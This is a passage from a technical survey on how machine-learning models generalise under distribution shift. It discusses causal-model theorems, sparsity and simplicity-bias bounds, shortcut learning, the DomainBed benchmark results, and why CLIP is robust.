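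If the agent's decisions always come within a small margin $\delta$ of the best achievable result, the observer recovers an approximate model whose errors shrink in proportion to $\delta$, though it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions under these changes.

In supervised learning, data on a disease and a symptom may fit "the disease causes the symptom" and "the symptom causes the disease" equally well. If a new ward gives every patient a drug that suppresses the symptom, the disease stays as common under the first account and becomes rarer under the second. A learner that handles every such shift must identify which account is true, and Richens and Everitt point out that the joint distribution of the two variables is not enough to identify it without further assumptions. Any proof that some kind of data cannot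 identify causes therefore also proves that the same data cannot guarantee robustness to all of these shifts. Unlabelled data from the new ward can in principle help.

This supports the view that the choice must come from varied data less than the paper's title suggests. The agent has to cope with changes to *every* relevant variable, which is far more than coping with the next ten hospitals. "Learning" a causal model here means that the agent's decisions across all those changes contain the same information as the model, whether or not anyone could find a graph inside the agent. The theorem also does not depend on how the agent became robust, so a preference for simple hypotheses that led to robust decisions would satisfy it as well as training on labelled environments would. Richens and Everitt note that a simple reward signal may not be enough, because no agent can learn a causal model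 that its training data do not identify.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose decisions affect the environment that determines their success, and this includes most of what people ordinarily call acting. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such agents. A later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) claims in its title that it does, "even under mediation". Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt extended the programme from robust agents to general ones in *General agents contain world models* (2025), and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) seeks similar theorems for decisions under uncertainty. Work on IRM has also continued, and *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) adapts it to data without labels.

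*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, the boldest recent statement of the causal view, argues that any algorithm with a guarantee on new distributions must encode causal structure, and recommends IRM as a remedy for distribution shift. Its theorem assumes that the features are already divided into causal and spurious ones, a division the learner would have to discover. Its claim that IRM recovers the causal features depends on "sufficient environment diversity". In the linear model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed, sufficient diversity requires more environments than environmental features, and every example must be labelled with the environment that produced it.

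## The view that a preference for simple hypotheses can make the choice

Comparing environments requires data from many of them and a record of which environment each example came from. Most datasets have neither. But a single training distribution may be enough if the learner prefers simple hypotheses, a preference usually called Occam's razor. For example, nobody thinks a cat classifier must see photographs with a yellow corner pixel before it can ignore that pixel, since a rule that ignores it is simpler than one that reverses its answer when the pixel changes.

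Aaronson and colleagues turn the idea into a theorem by defining "simple" exactly. Each input has $n$ features, such as the columns of a table, and a hypothesis is $k$-sparse if its answer depends on at most $k$ of them. "Emeralds are green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "emeralds are grue" also depends on the date, so a learner limited to one feature can return "green" but not "grue".

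### Rules that use few features

Suppose the true rule $f$ is $k$-sparse and the learner considers only $k$-sparse hypotheses. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the rules available for any one choice of $k$ features. Then there is a constant $C$ such that

$$m \;\ge\; C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

i.i.d. training examples are enough for the following guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis $h$ in the class that fits all the examples has error at most $\epsilon$ on every test distribution that matches training on the features that $h$ or $f$ uses. There are at most $2k$ of these features, and matching means that they have the same joint distribution in both places. All other features can change in any way, and can even take values that never occurred in training.

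The transfer to a new distribution takes one step. Whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution under $P$ and $Q$, then

$$\Pr_Q[h\neq f] = \Pr_P[h\neq f],$$

and the ordinary sample bound keeps the right-hand side below $\epsilon$.

That bound depends on the VC dimension of all the $k$-sparse rules together. There are at most $n^k$ ways to choose the features, and each choice gives a class of VC dimension at most $d$. One such class can produce only polynomially many labellings of a set of points, so shattering a set of many more than $d$ points takes exponentially many such classes. Aaronson and colleagues show that the combined class has VC dimension at most $4d + 10k\ln n$.

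Searching over features requires few extra examples because of the logarithm. Suppose a disease depends on 5 of a million genetic markers, each present or absent, so $k\ln n$ is about 69. There are about $8\times10^{27}$ ways to choose the five markers, and each choice allows $2^{32}$ rules. The bound for finite classes, $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln(|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$, gives 536 patients at 5% error and 99% confidence if doctors already know which markers matter, and 1,822 if they don't. Doubling the number of markers to two million adds about 70 patients.

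A hospital on another continent could then use the rule even if its patients differed on all the other markers, provided each combination of the ten or fewer relevant markers was as common there as in the training data. However, the theorem covers only the number of patients needed, not the computing time, and Aaronson and colleagues leave the design of efficient search algorithms open.

The match can also be partial. If the weight ratio for the relevant features alone is at least $r$, the theorem holds with $r\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$ in the sample size. With noisy labels, and a sample that grows as $1/(r\epsilon)^2$, the test error is at most

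$$\frac{\mathrm{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\epsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest training risk of any $k$-sparse rule and $\lambda$ is the lowest joint error. If $\mathrm{opt}$ is 3% and $\lambda$ is 5%, the limit is $8\%+\epsilon$ for an exact match and $16\%+\epsilon$ for $r = 1/2$.

### Which sparse rule the learner returns

The guarantee depends on the features used by both the learned rule and the true one. Limiting the number of features does not by itself exclude the bad rule. A learner allowed two features can still return "cat XOR pixel colour", and the guarantee then covers only test distributions in which the pixel stays red.

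Choosing the rule that uses the fewest features does exclude any rule that depends on a feature that never varied in training. Replacing that feature with its constant value gives a rule that fits the training data equally well and uses one feature fewer. Of the 1,024 rules that depend in different ways on ten constant pixels, only the ordinary cat rule remains.

But a preference for few features does not help a learner choose between features that varied together in training. If birds were photographed only in nature and cars only in cities, a rule using shape alone and a rule using background alone both classify every training image correctly. If the learner returns the background rule, the theorem's guarantee applies only when shape and background have the same joint distribution at test as in training. A photograph of a bird in a street breaks this condition, so the guarantee does not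 apply when the two rules disagree.

### Rules that depend on a few directions

Counting features makes sense only if the features are the right ones. The brightness of a photograph is a single quantity, but a rule that depends on it uses every pixel. If someone stored the same photographs with brightness as a separate column, the rule would be 1-sparse. Aaronson and colleagues point out that the choice of coordinates is often arbitrary, and that the first layer of a neural network usually mixes its inputs.

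They therefore extend the theorem to subspace juntas, which are rules of the form

$$f(x) = g(Wx),$$

where $W$ is a matrix with $k$ rows. The rule may look at every input but uses only $k$ weighted sums of them. For the brightness rule, $k = 1$ and $W$ averages the pixels. The guarantee is the same as before, except that training and test distributions must now match on the directions that the learned and true rules use. They can differ arbitrarily in every other direction.

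There are infinitely many possible directions, so counting choices no longer works. Aaronson and colleagues give an example in which $g$ is one fixed function, equal to 1 when the whole-number part of its input is odd and 0 otherwise. A class containing only $g$ has VC dimension zero, but if the learner may apply $g$ along any direction, the VC dimension is infinite. They avoid this by building $g$ from a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, which covers classifiers made from networks with piecewise polynomial units. If there are $t$ inequalities of degree at most $\ell$, the VC dimension is at most

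$$2\left(kn + t\binom{k+\ell}{\ell}\right)\log_2\big(12t(\ell+1)\big).$$

The number of inputs, $n$, now appears directly rather than through its logarithm. This is unavoidable, because even rules that check whether a single weighted sum is positive have VC dimension $n$. With a million inputs, the explicit formula of Blumer and colleagues requires about 1.3 billion examples at 5% error. Searching a million genetic markers therefore took few examples because we assumed that the markers were the right features to count.

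### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also studied sparsity in real data from the 2024 American Community Survey. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They took data on about 81,000 Californians, held some out and trained on the rest, then tested on about 59,000 Texans. The data had 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the features normally used for this task.

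They fitted logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. With a stronger penalty, the model uses fewer columns. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for high and low earners.

| Columns in use | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
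| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Going from 102 columns to 702 barely changes performance in California but lowers it by more than nine points in Texas. Denser models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states, as one would expect if the theorem describes what is happening. But Aaronson and colleagues call the result an association, because they could compare only individual columns and don't know which features the true rule uses. Some of the drop may also have occurred because categories that exist only in California became columns of zeros for Texas, so any weight on them had no effect.

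The sparsest model is not the best one for Texas, and Californian data alone do not show which model is. Held-out accuracy in California peaks at about 449 columns, where accuracy in Texas is 86.2%, about half a point below the best accuracy there.

### The preference built into neural networks

Engineers rarely limit a neural network to a few features, so the case for simplicity in deep learning is that networks tend to learn simple functions without being explicitly restricted to them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that produces a given output. Almost all possible data are complex in this sense. Among bit strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets are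 different, and Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of many image and tabular datasets far below their original size.

They then looked for the same preference in networks. In one experiment, they turned tables, such as records of airline delays, into images with one pixel per column and trained image classifiers on them. These classifiers are designed for images, where neighbouring pixels are related. Neighbouring columns in a table need not be, but the classifiers still performed well. In another experiment, they generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from $(2+i)\times i$. The probability that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its formula, and larger versions of the model assigned simple sequences more probability than smaller ones.

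Some of this preference exists before training. Goldblum and colleagues also generated sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2, an older model, with random weights. These copies produced repetitive sequences far more often than complicated ones.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. A hard bias removes hypotheses from the class, while a soft one keeps them all but favours some over others. Suppose a learner fits a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that rises steeply with the degree of each term. When the points lie on a line, it returns the line, because the higher terms would increase the penalty without improving the fit. When the points follow a complicated curve, it uses the higher terms. Wilson compared this learner with unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and 15 on three problems, and it matched or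 outperformed both at every sample size.

Wilson suggests that larger networks have a stronger preference for simplicity because adding parameters multiplies the settings that give simple functions faster than those that give complicated ones. In support, he cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent, so the preference cannot come only from the training method.

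Both papers back this up with a bound. If $K(h)$ is the length in bits of the shortest self-contained program for $h$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every hypothesis satisfies

$$R_P(h) \;\le\; \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 99% confidence, a classifier with a 10,000-bit description, trained on a million photographs, has a risk at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error. This kind of bound explains generalisation in networks for which the VC bound is useless, but it is still an i.i.d. guarantee. The XOR rule reverses the answer when the pixel is yellow. If describing that reversal takes 30 more bits, the rule's bound is higher by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and both bounds cover only photographs with red pixels.

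A learner that halves a rule's probability for each extra bit would still favour the ordinary rule over the XOR rule by about a billion to one. The preference therefore does make the choice, and the choice is right if shorter rules are also more likely to hold in the world. The bound neither assumes nor proves that they are. Goldblum and colleagues study whether one learner can handle many problems, and they distinguish this from failure on out-of-distribution samples.

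### When the shortcut is the simplest rule

The same preference can select a spurious feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features predict the label perfectly but differ in simplicity. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. The simplest feature needs one piece, with positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other, while a more complex feature needs four because the positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

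Networks trained on one simple feature and many complex ones used only the simple one. When Shah and colleagues scrambled the complex features, the networks still ranked positive examples above negative ones perfectly. When they scrambled the simple feature, performance fell to chance. This held even with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the simple one.

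The same happened with images. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. These networks would be useless to someone who wanted a vehicle classifier once the digits stopped matching the vehicles.

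In these experiments, the simple and complex features predicted the labels equally well on the training distribution. Shah and colleagues also tried a simple feature that was only 95% accurate alongside complex ones that were 100% accurate. The networks still used only the simple feature, memorised most of the training examples that feature got wrong, and had about 5% error on new data from the same distribution. The preference for simplicity therefore did harm even without a change of distribution. Neither averaging the answers of several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs removed this preference.

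Shah and colleagues prove a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, but extending it from their datasets to ordinary ones rests on their conjecture that real spurious features, such as backgrounds, are usually simpler than the features people care about. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that researchers rely on partly artificial datasets because they lack a general definition of a feature. Simplicity bias may also cause harm without an obvious shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a model can perform worse on one group than another, even in balanced data, just because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

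### How the amount of data changes the choice

Simplicity therefore seems to help in some cases and hurt in others. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when each happens. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of $N$ examples, one can first send a model, at a cost of $L$ bits, and then correct its predictions, at an average cost of $c$ bits per label. The total is

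$$L + Nc.$$

A learner that minimises this total chooses a cheap model when data are scarce and an accurate one when data are plentiful. It switches from model 1 to a more expensive model 2 at

$$N^* = \frac{L_2 - L_1}{c_1 - c_2}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colour shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode. The intended shape rule takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.3 per label. A third model, which also uses complicated cues specific to the training environments, takes 20,000 bits and leaves 0.2 per label. A learner that minimises the total number of bits uses colour up to 9,500 examples, shape from there to 180,000, and the complicated cues after that. Between those two sizes, the learner has enough data to reject the shortcut, and its preference for simplicity still keeps it from using the complicated cues.

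Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. The label was whether a digit was small or large, the digit's colour was a simple spurious feature, and a column of pixels at the edge carried one of many watermark patterns. Using the watermarks required memorising the patterns, so adding patterns made that feature more complex. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. In the watermark experiments, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sample sizes and then fell, so beyond that point more data from the same source made the networks less robust.

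This account doesn't help when the shortcut predicts the training labels as well as the intended rule does, because then $c_1 = c_2$ in the formula and the switch never happens. The car and truck images come close to this case. Also, in this account each model uses a separate set of features, whereas the trained networks moved gradually from one feature to another.

### Simple in which language?

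The oldest objection to Occam's razor is that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the hypotheses. Goodman's speakers of "grue" are one example, and the description of photographs by $u = x \oplus y$ is another. Subspace juntas don't solve this, because they allow only linear changes of coordinates and XOR is not linear.

The objection can also be stated precisely. For any preference among hypotheses, written as probabilities $P(h)$ that add up to 1, there is a code in which each $h$ has a length of about $\log_2(1/P(h))$ bits. The hypotheses that $P$ favours are the short ones in this code, so every such preference is a preference for simplicity in some language. The compression bound holds for any such code fixed before the data are seen, so it does not determine which language is right. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, critically examines the claim that weighting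 every computer program by its length gives Occam's razor a foundation.

A standard reply is that the choice of language matters only up to a constant. A program can translate one general-purpose language into another, so a hypothesis's lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, changing the language can lengthen the true rule by 1,000 bits and shorten a rival by 1,000, a shift of 2,000 bits in the comparison. If each example favours the true rule by a tenth of a bit, 20,000 examples make up for that. This works when the rival makes worse predictions in training. When the two rules tie on the training distribution, the choice between them still depends on the language, however much data arrives.

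Aaronson and colleagues reply instead that, as a fact about the world, experience arrives through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing. This is reasonable for a census table or a set of genetic markers, where people chose the columns for their meaning. It is much less convincing for photographs, because no five pixels determine whether a photograph shows a cat. Someone has to turn the pixels into meaningful features first, and a network that learns those features from the same photographs could just as well learn $u$.

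In practice, the learner's design sets the language. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed only the activation function, which a network applies to the weighted sum in each unit. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. On images that combined a digit with a photograph, ReLU networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With the same training images and labels, other activation functions made the networks rely more on the photograph or even more on the digit.

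ReLU also affects how a network continues a pattern. A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) stress in *Exactness at Inference* that the outermost pieces continue in a straight line forever. Suppose a network has learned $x^2$ for inputs between $-1$ and 4, and its last piece follows the slope of the curve at 4. At $x = 10$ it predicts 64, but the correct value is 100. As a polynomial, $x^2$ is very simple, but a ReLU network can only approximate it with many linear pieces. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model extrapolates correctly only when its form matches the process that produced the data.

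Wilson is more optimistic because networks also learn which inputs to treat as similar. A network that predicts the angle of a face can place faces with similar angles close together internally, even when their pixels are very different. He reports that such a network can correctly predict a 60-degree angle after training only on distant angles. This is an advantage over comparing pixels, but it depends on the network learning a similarity that still holds at the missing angles.

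The best reply to the language objection is empirical. The experiments of Goldblum and colleagues suggest that the languages built into ordinary networks suit data from many unrelated fields, which would be a strange coincidence if all languages were equally good. But these experiments mostly measure performance on the training distribution. They make it unlikely that networks favour rules like "grue", but they don't establish that a vehicle's shape is simpler for a network than a digit printed beside it. Marty and colleagues measure a model's description length by how quickly a given learner picks it up from examples, so on their account the same rule can be simple for one network and complex for another. They suggest that pretraining on diverse data can shorten the description of the intended rule.

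### When the true rule is complicated

Even in a sensible language, the correct rule may be more complex than its rivals. Teney and colleagues looked for such cases by using an outer training loop to adjust the activation function so that networks generalised better. For image classification, the search gained little over ReLU, and one version produced a smooth variant of ReLU already in use. On 16 tabular datasets, standard networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap by allowing more abrupt changes. A single activation function learned across 22 arithmetic and similar tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

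Teney and colleagues accept that the preference for simplicity is very effective on average, but their results show that it isn't always the best one. A learner that prefers smooth functions starts at a disadvantage when a small change in the input can change the output sharply. In tabular data, for example, a change from Saturday to Monday can reverse the answer, and in modular arithmetic, adding 1 can take the result from the highest value to zero.

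Wilson can reply that a learner with a soft bias towards simplicity will still choose a complicated function when the data require one, as the polynomial learner does. But the networks of Shah and colleagues relied on the simple feature even when it was wrong for one example in twenty. Also, when a simple rule and a complicated one fit the training distribution equally well, the data never require the complicated one. If the doctor's rule is "cancer if the lesion has an irregular border" and every cancerous lesion in training is also large, a learner for which size is the simpler feature will use size.

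Someone could make the learner prefer more complex rules, but they would need to know how complex, and in which respect. Teney and colleagues found the activation function that favoured photographs by scoring candidates on validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Those images come from outside the training distribution, and they directly distinguish between rules that fit the training data equally well.

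## The view that ordinary training on broad data is enough in practice

Many engineers accept the tie argument but still use ERM, because they expect the shifts they meet to be milder than the argument's worst case. In practice, the correct labels for cats and dogs don't swap when a corner pixel turns yellow. A new hospital has a different scanner and somewhat older patients, but tumours look much the same there. If a shift turns out to be severe, engineers can collect data that include it and add them to the training set, so the model is trained on inputs of that kind.

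In the density-ratio bound, $B\,R_P(h) + u$, broader training data reduce $u$, the share of test inputs outside the training support, but can increase $B$. If the training data mix 100 sources in equal shares, an example can be up to 100 times as common in one source as in the mixture, so the error on a single source can be up to 100 times the average. An average error of 0.1% then guarantees only that no source has an error above 10%. The bound is therefore useful for broad data only when the model is very accurate, as large networks trained on a lot of data often are.

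### DomainBed

The main experimental support for this view comes from DomainBed, a testbed for methods that train on several environments, which this literature calls domains. By 2020 researchers had published dozens of such methods, each tested with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, reimplemented eight of them alongside ERM and found that none beat it by a significant margin. The conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), compares ERM with thirteen other methods and required training 58,000 networks. The scores below come from that version.

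DomainBed has seven image datasets. One contains the coloured digits already used to test IRM, and another contains digits rotated by various angles. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife pictures from cameras in different places. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with paintings, clip art and other styles. In each run, the experimenters hide one domain, train on the others and test on the hidden one.

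The alternatives to ordinary training include IRM; group DRO, which gives more weight to domains with larger errors; and CORAL, which pushes the network's internal features to have the same mean and covariance in every domain. For each algorithm and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the step size or the strength of a penalty, then chose among them using three different rules.

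- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation leaves out each training domain in turn, picks the settings that do best on the omitted domains, and retrains on all of them.
- Oracle selection uses images from the hidden domain. It is not a fair way to score a method, but it indicates how much better selection could be.

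| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL | Rivals that beat ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6% | 65.4% | 64.8% | 67.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 65.0% | 6 of 13 |
| Oracle | 68.7% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 69.2% | 2 of 13 |

CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm they tested beats ERM by more than one point. Nearly two-thirds of CORAL's lead comes from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, where its scores varied most between repetitions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report that no improvement over ERM is statistically significant, but with three repetitions a modest real advantage would be easy to miss.

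The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average accuracy from 62.8% to 66.6%, a gain about four times CORAL's lead over ERM under training-domain validation.

"ERM" here means more than minimising error on the benchmark's training images. Except on the digits, the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The experimenters also cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images at random. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such augmentation as removing features. For example, a network that sees the same images in random tints is less likely to rely on tint. The decision that tint should not matter is an inductive bias chosen by people.

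Matching competing methods is also a low standard on some datasets. ERM scored only 46.1% on Terra Incognita and 40.9% on DomainNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask whether ERM is the best achievable or just as poor as every alternative.

### Why a method needs a selection rule

The coloured digits are the dataset whose spurious feature is known, so IRM ought to do well there. IRM scored 52.0% against ERM's 51.5% under training-domain validation, and 67.7% against 57.8% under oracle selection.

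The IRM penalty was meant to stop the network from using colour, and some of the IRM models evidently relied on it less. But colour improves accuracy in the training domains, so training-domain validation selected models that relied on it more.

IRM with its penalty set to zero is ERM, so "IRM" names a range of learners, and using it requires a rule for choosing one. One such rule, training-domain validation, assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones. Another, leave-one-domain-out validation, assumes that all the domains come from a common distribution over domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, since choosing the rule means making an assumption about the new domain that the training data cannot test.

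ERM also needs a rule for choosing among trained models. On Terra Incognita, choosing by accuracy at the hidden camera (oracle selection) instead of held-out accuracy at the other cameras raised its score from 46.1% to 53.0%. The same search had produced models that worked better at the hidden camera, but selecting by accuracy at the other cameras missed them.

Yu (2024) objects in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that information about the test domain can still leak into DomainBed scores through the range of settings researchers search and the pretrained weights. Yu recommends using weights from self-supervised training, which uses no human labels, and testing each trained model on several domains instead of one.

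### Bounds for ERM over many domains

Perhaps the rival methods fail to beat ERM because there is little room to improve on it. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*. They assume covariate shift, and that the $n$ training domains are independent draws from the same distribution over domains that future domains come from. The learner gets $m$ examples from each training domain, and the goal is low average error on future domains.

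For typical hypothesis classes, the error of ERM then exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the class by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Gouk and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case. With 100 domains and 1,000 images from each, the two terms are about 0.003 and 0.1, before constants. Ten times as many images from the same domains would leave the larger term at 0.1, while ten times as many domains would reduce it to about 0.03.

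The lower bound uses an extreme case in which each domain contains a single image, repeated $m$ times. A hundred domains with 1,000 images each then provide only 100 distinct images, and drawing a new domain is the same as drawing a new image. The i.i.d. assumption remains, but it now applies to domains instead of images. If every training hospital is in a rich city and the next one is a rural clinic, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

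Arjovsky reaches the same conclusion about average error, but adds that ERM is optimal only for someone who assumes nothing about how the domains vary. A person who knows that scanners change but tumours don't may be able to do better.

Gouk and colleagues also study two narrower settings. If all domains lie within a small distance $\sigma$ of each other, ERM can do well with only a few of them, with up to $\sigma$ in extra error. If every input has a similar probability in every domain, within a factor of $\rho$, one domain can be enough. The excess error is at most $(\rho-1)$ times the training error plus a term that shrinks with more data, so a training error of 2% with $\rho = 3$ contributes at most 4 percentage points. This result is close to the density-ratio bound and also excludes inputs that training could never produce.

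Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, study what a learner can achieve when nothing connects the new domain to the old ones. Their example is diagnostic tools built at data-rich hospitals and used in rural areas. They keep every hypothesis whose error is at most $\beta$ at every source hospital, and require the learner to do about as well in the new place as the worst of these hypotheses. Returning any of them is enough. But if one of them is wrong about every rural patient, any hypothesis meets the requirement. Dwork and colleagues give the same reason as the tie argument, that nothing in the source data favours one of these hypotheses over another.

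Their main result concerns how many examples are needed. In the worst case, this number grows in proportion to the number of sources times the VC dimension. If the benchmark set also includes hypotheses that fail at up to 1% of the sources, the number of sources drops out of the formula. With 10,000 sources, that means about 100 times fewer examples, ignoring logarithms.

*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2026) offers another explanation of the DomainBed results. It shows that, under some conditions, minimising the average training error over the source domains (ERM) gives a nearly optimal error rate, even if the learner does not know or estimate how far the target is from the sources. "Nearly optimal" is relative to the best possible learner, so on a hard problem ERM can be nearly optimal and still wrong most of the time. The results also imply a no-free-lunch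 theorem, which is expected because low error on the target requires some condition relating it to the sources.

### Training domains that differ in the right way

A lower bound on the number of training domains, such as Wang and colleagues', can explain why ERM fails with few domains but not why it sometimes succeeds with few. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) proposes that ERM approaches an invariant predictor when the training domains differ enough from each other.

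This view is partly right. In the river example, suppose someone had wired one of the two meters backwards, so that their sensitivities were 10 and $-10$ instead of 10 and 20. The correlation between meter and pollutant then cancels in the pooled data. Least squares gives the meter a weight of zero and the factory's release a weight of 1, which is the invariant predictor. ERM therefore finds this predictor without site labels.

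But the sites with sensitivities 10 and 20 also differ a lot, and ERM fails badly in that case. For ERM to work, the domains have to differ in a way that makes the spurious feature useless on average.

Zheng and Teng's example has the same weakness. A label depends on a cause plus noise of variance $b$, and a spurious measurement equals the label plus noise of variance $c$. Least squares gives the spurious measurement a weight of $b/(b+c)$. They set $b = 1$ and build one dataset with $c = 1, 2, 3$ in its three domains and another with $c$ running from 1 to 30. On pooled data, the weight is $1/3$ in the narrow dataset and about 0.06 in the varied one. However, a single domain with $c = 15.5$ would also give 0.06, because noise in the spurious measurement lowers its weight whether or not the domains differ.

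The coloured digits fit this reading too. Zheng and Teng compare the standard pair of training domains, where colour is wrong 10% and 20% of the time, with a pair where the rates are 10% and 50%. Colour is wrong 15% of the time on average in the standard pair and 30% in the other, while shape is wrong 25% of the time. ERM should therefore rely on colour in the standard pair and on shape in the other. Zheng and Teng report that performance rises with the degree of shift, which is consistent with this prediction.

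Their general theorem is harder to accept. It limits the fraction of training domains in which a predictor can be far from the correct rule, provided there are enough domains and the distance between any two is below a cap that grows with the number of domains. As worded, it applies to "any estimate", which includes a predictor that reverses every label and so is wrong in every domain. The theorem also sets no minimum distance between domains, so identical domains satisfy the cap.

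Zheng and Teng separately claim that ERM finds an invariant predictor when the causal relation between inputs and label is linear and no environment or hidden variable disturbs it. They concede that this assumption is limited. The assumption would also have to exclude inputs that are effects of the label, like the river meter.

### What broad pretraining data contribute

DomainBed's networks learned from at most a few million images. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs collected on the web, and it handled several shifts that years of specialised methods had not. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP models lose about 6.

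CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes of its robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Models that are more accurate on familiar images also tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones, so the researchers compared each model with others of equal ImageNet accuracy.

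To test whether language supervision improves robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images with captions and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The model trained with captions was no more robust. The researchers also used simple text matching to turn the captions of about 15 million web images into class labels, and trained on these without any language model. The result was about as good as CLIP training on the same images. Earlier work had already ruled out dataset size as the cause, because training on a random subset lowers accuracy but does not change robustness at a given accuracy. Fang and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the images accounts for nearly all of the gain in robustness.

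This result supports ordinary training, since the data mattered and the training method hardly did. But diverse images might help either by teaching the network features that carry over to kinds of image it has never seen, or simply by including the kinds of image used in the test.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled thousands of web images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort about 200 million more. At least 7.9% of the web images, or about 16 million, were renditions. ImageNet has a far smaller share, at least 0.4%. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images of different kinds and tested them on benchmarks after removing images of the wrong type.

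| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. This proportional drop stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap. An earlier study removed near-duplicates of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still generalised well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

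Training on natural photographs helps somewhat. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on these tests, and a model that has seen more photographs needs to train on fewer renditions to classify them with a given accuracy. But most of CLIP's success on drawings came from training on drawings. An engineer who only wants a working classifier may not mind, because the purpose of training on broad data is to make unfamiliar inputs familiar. That works only if someone has already collected the right kind of input, even if by accident.

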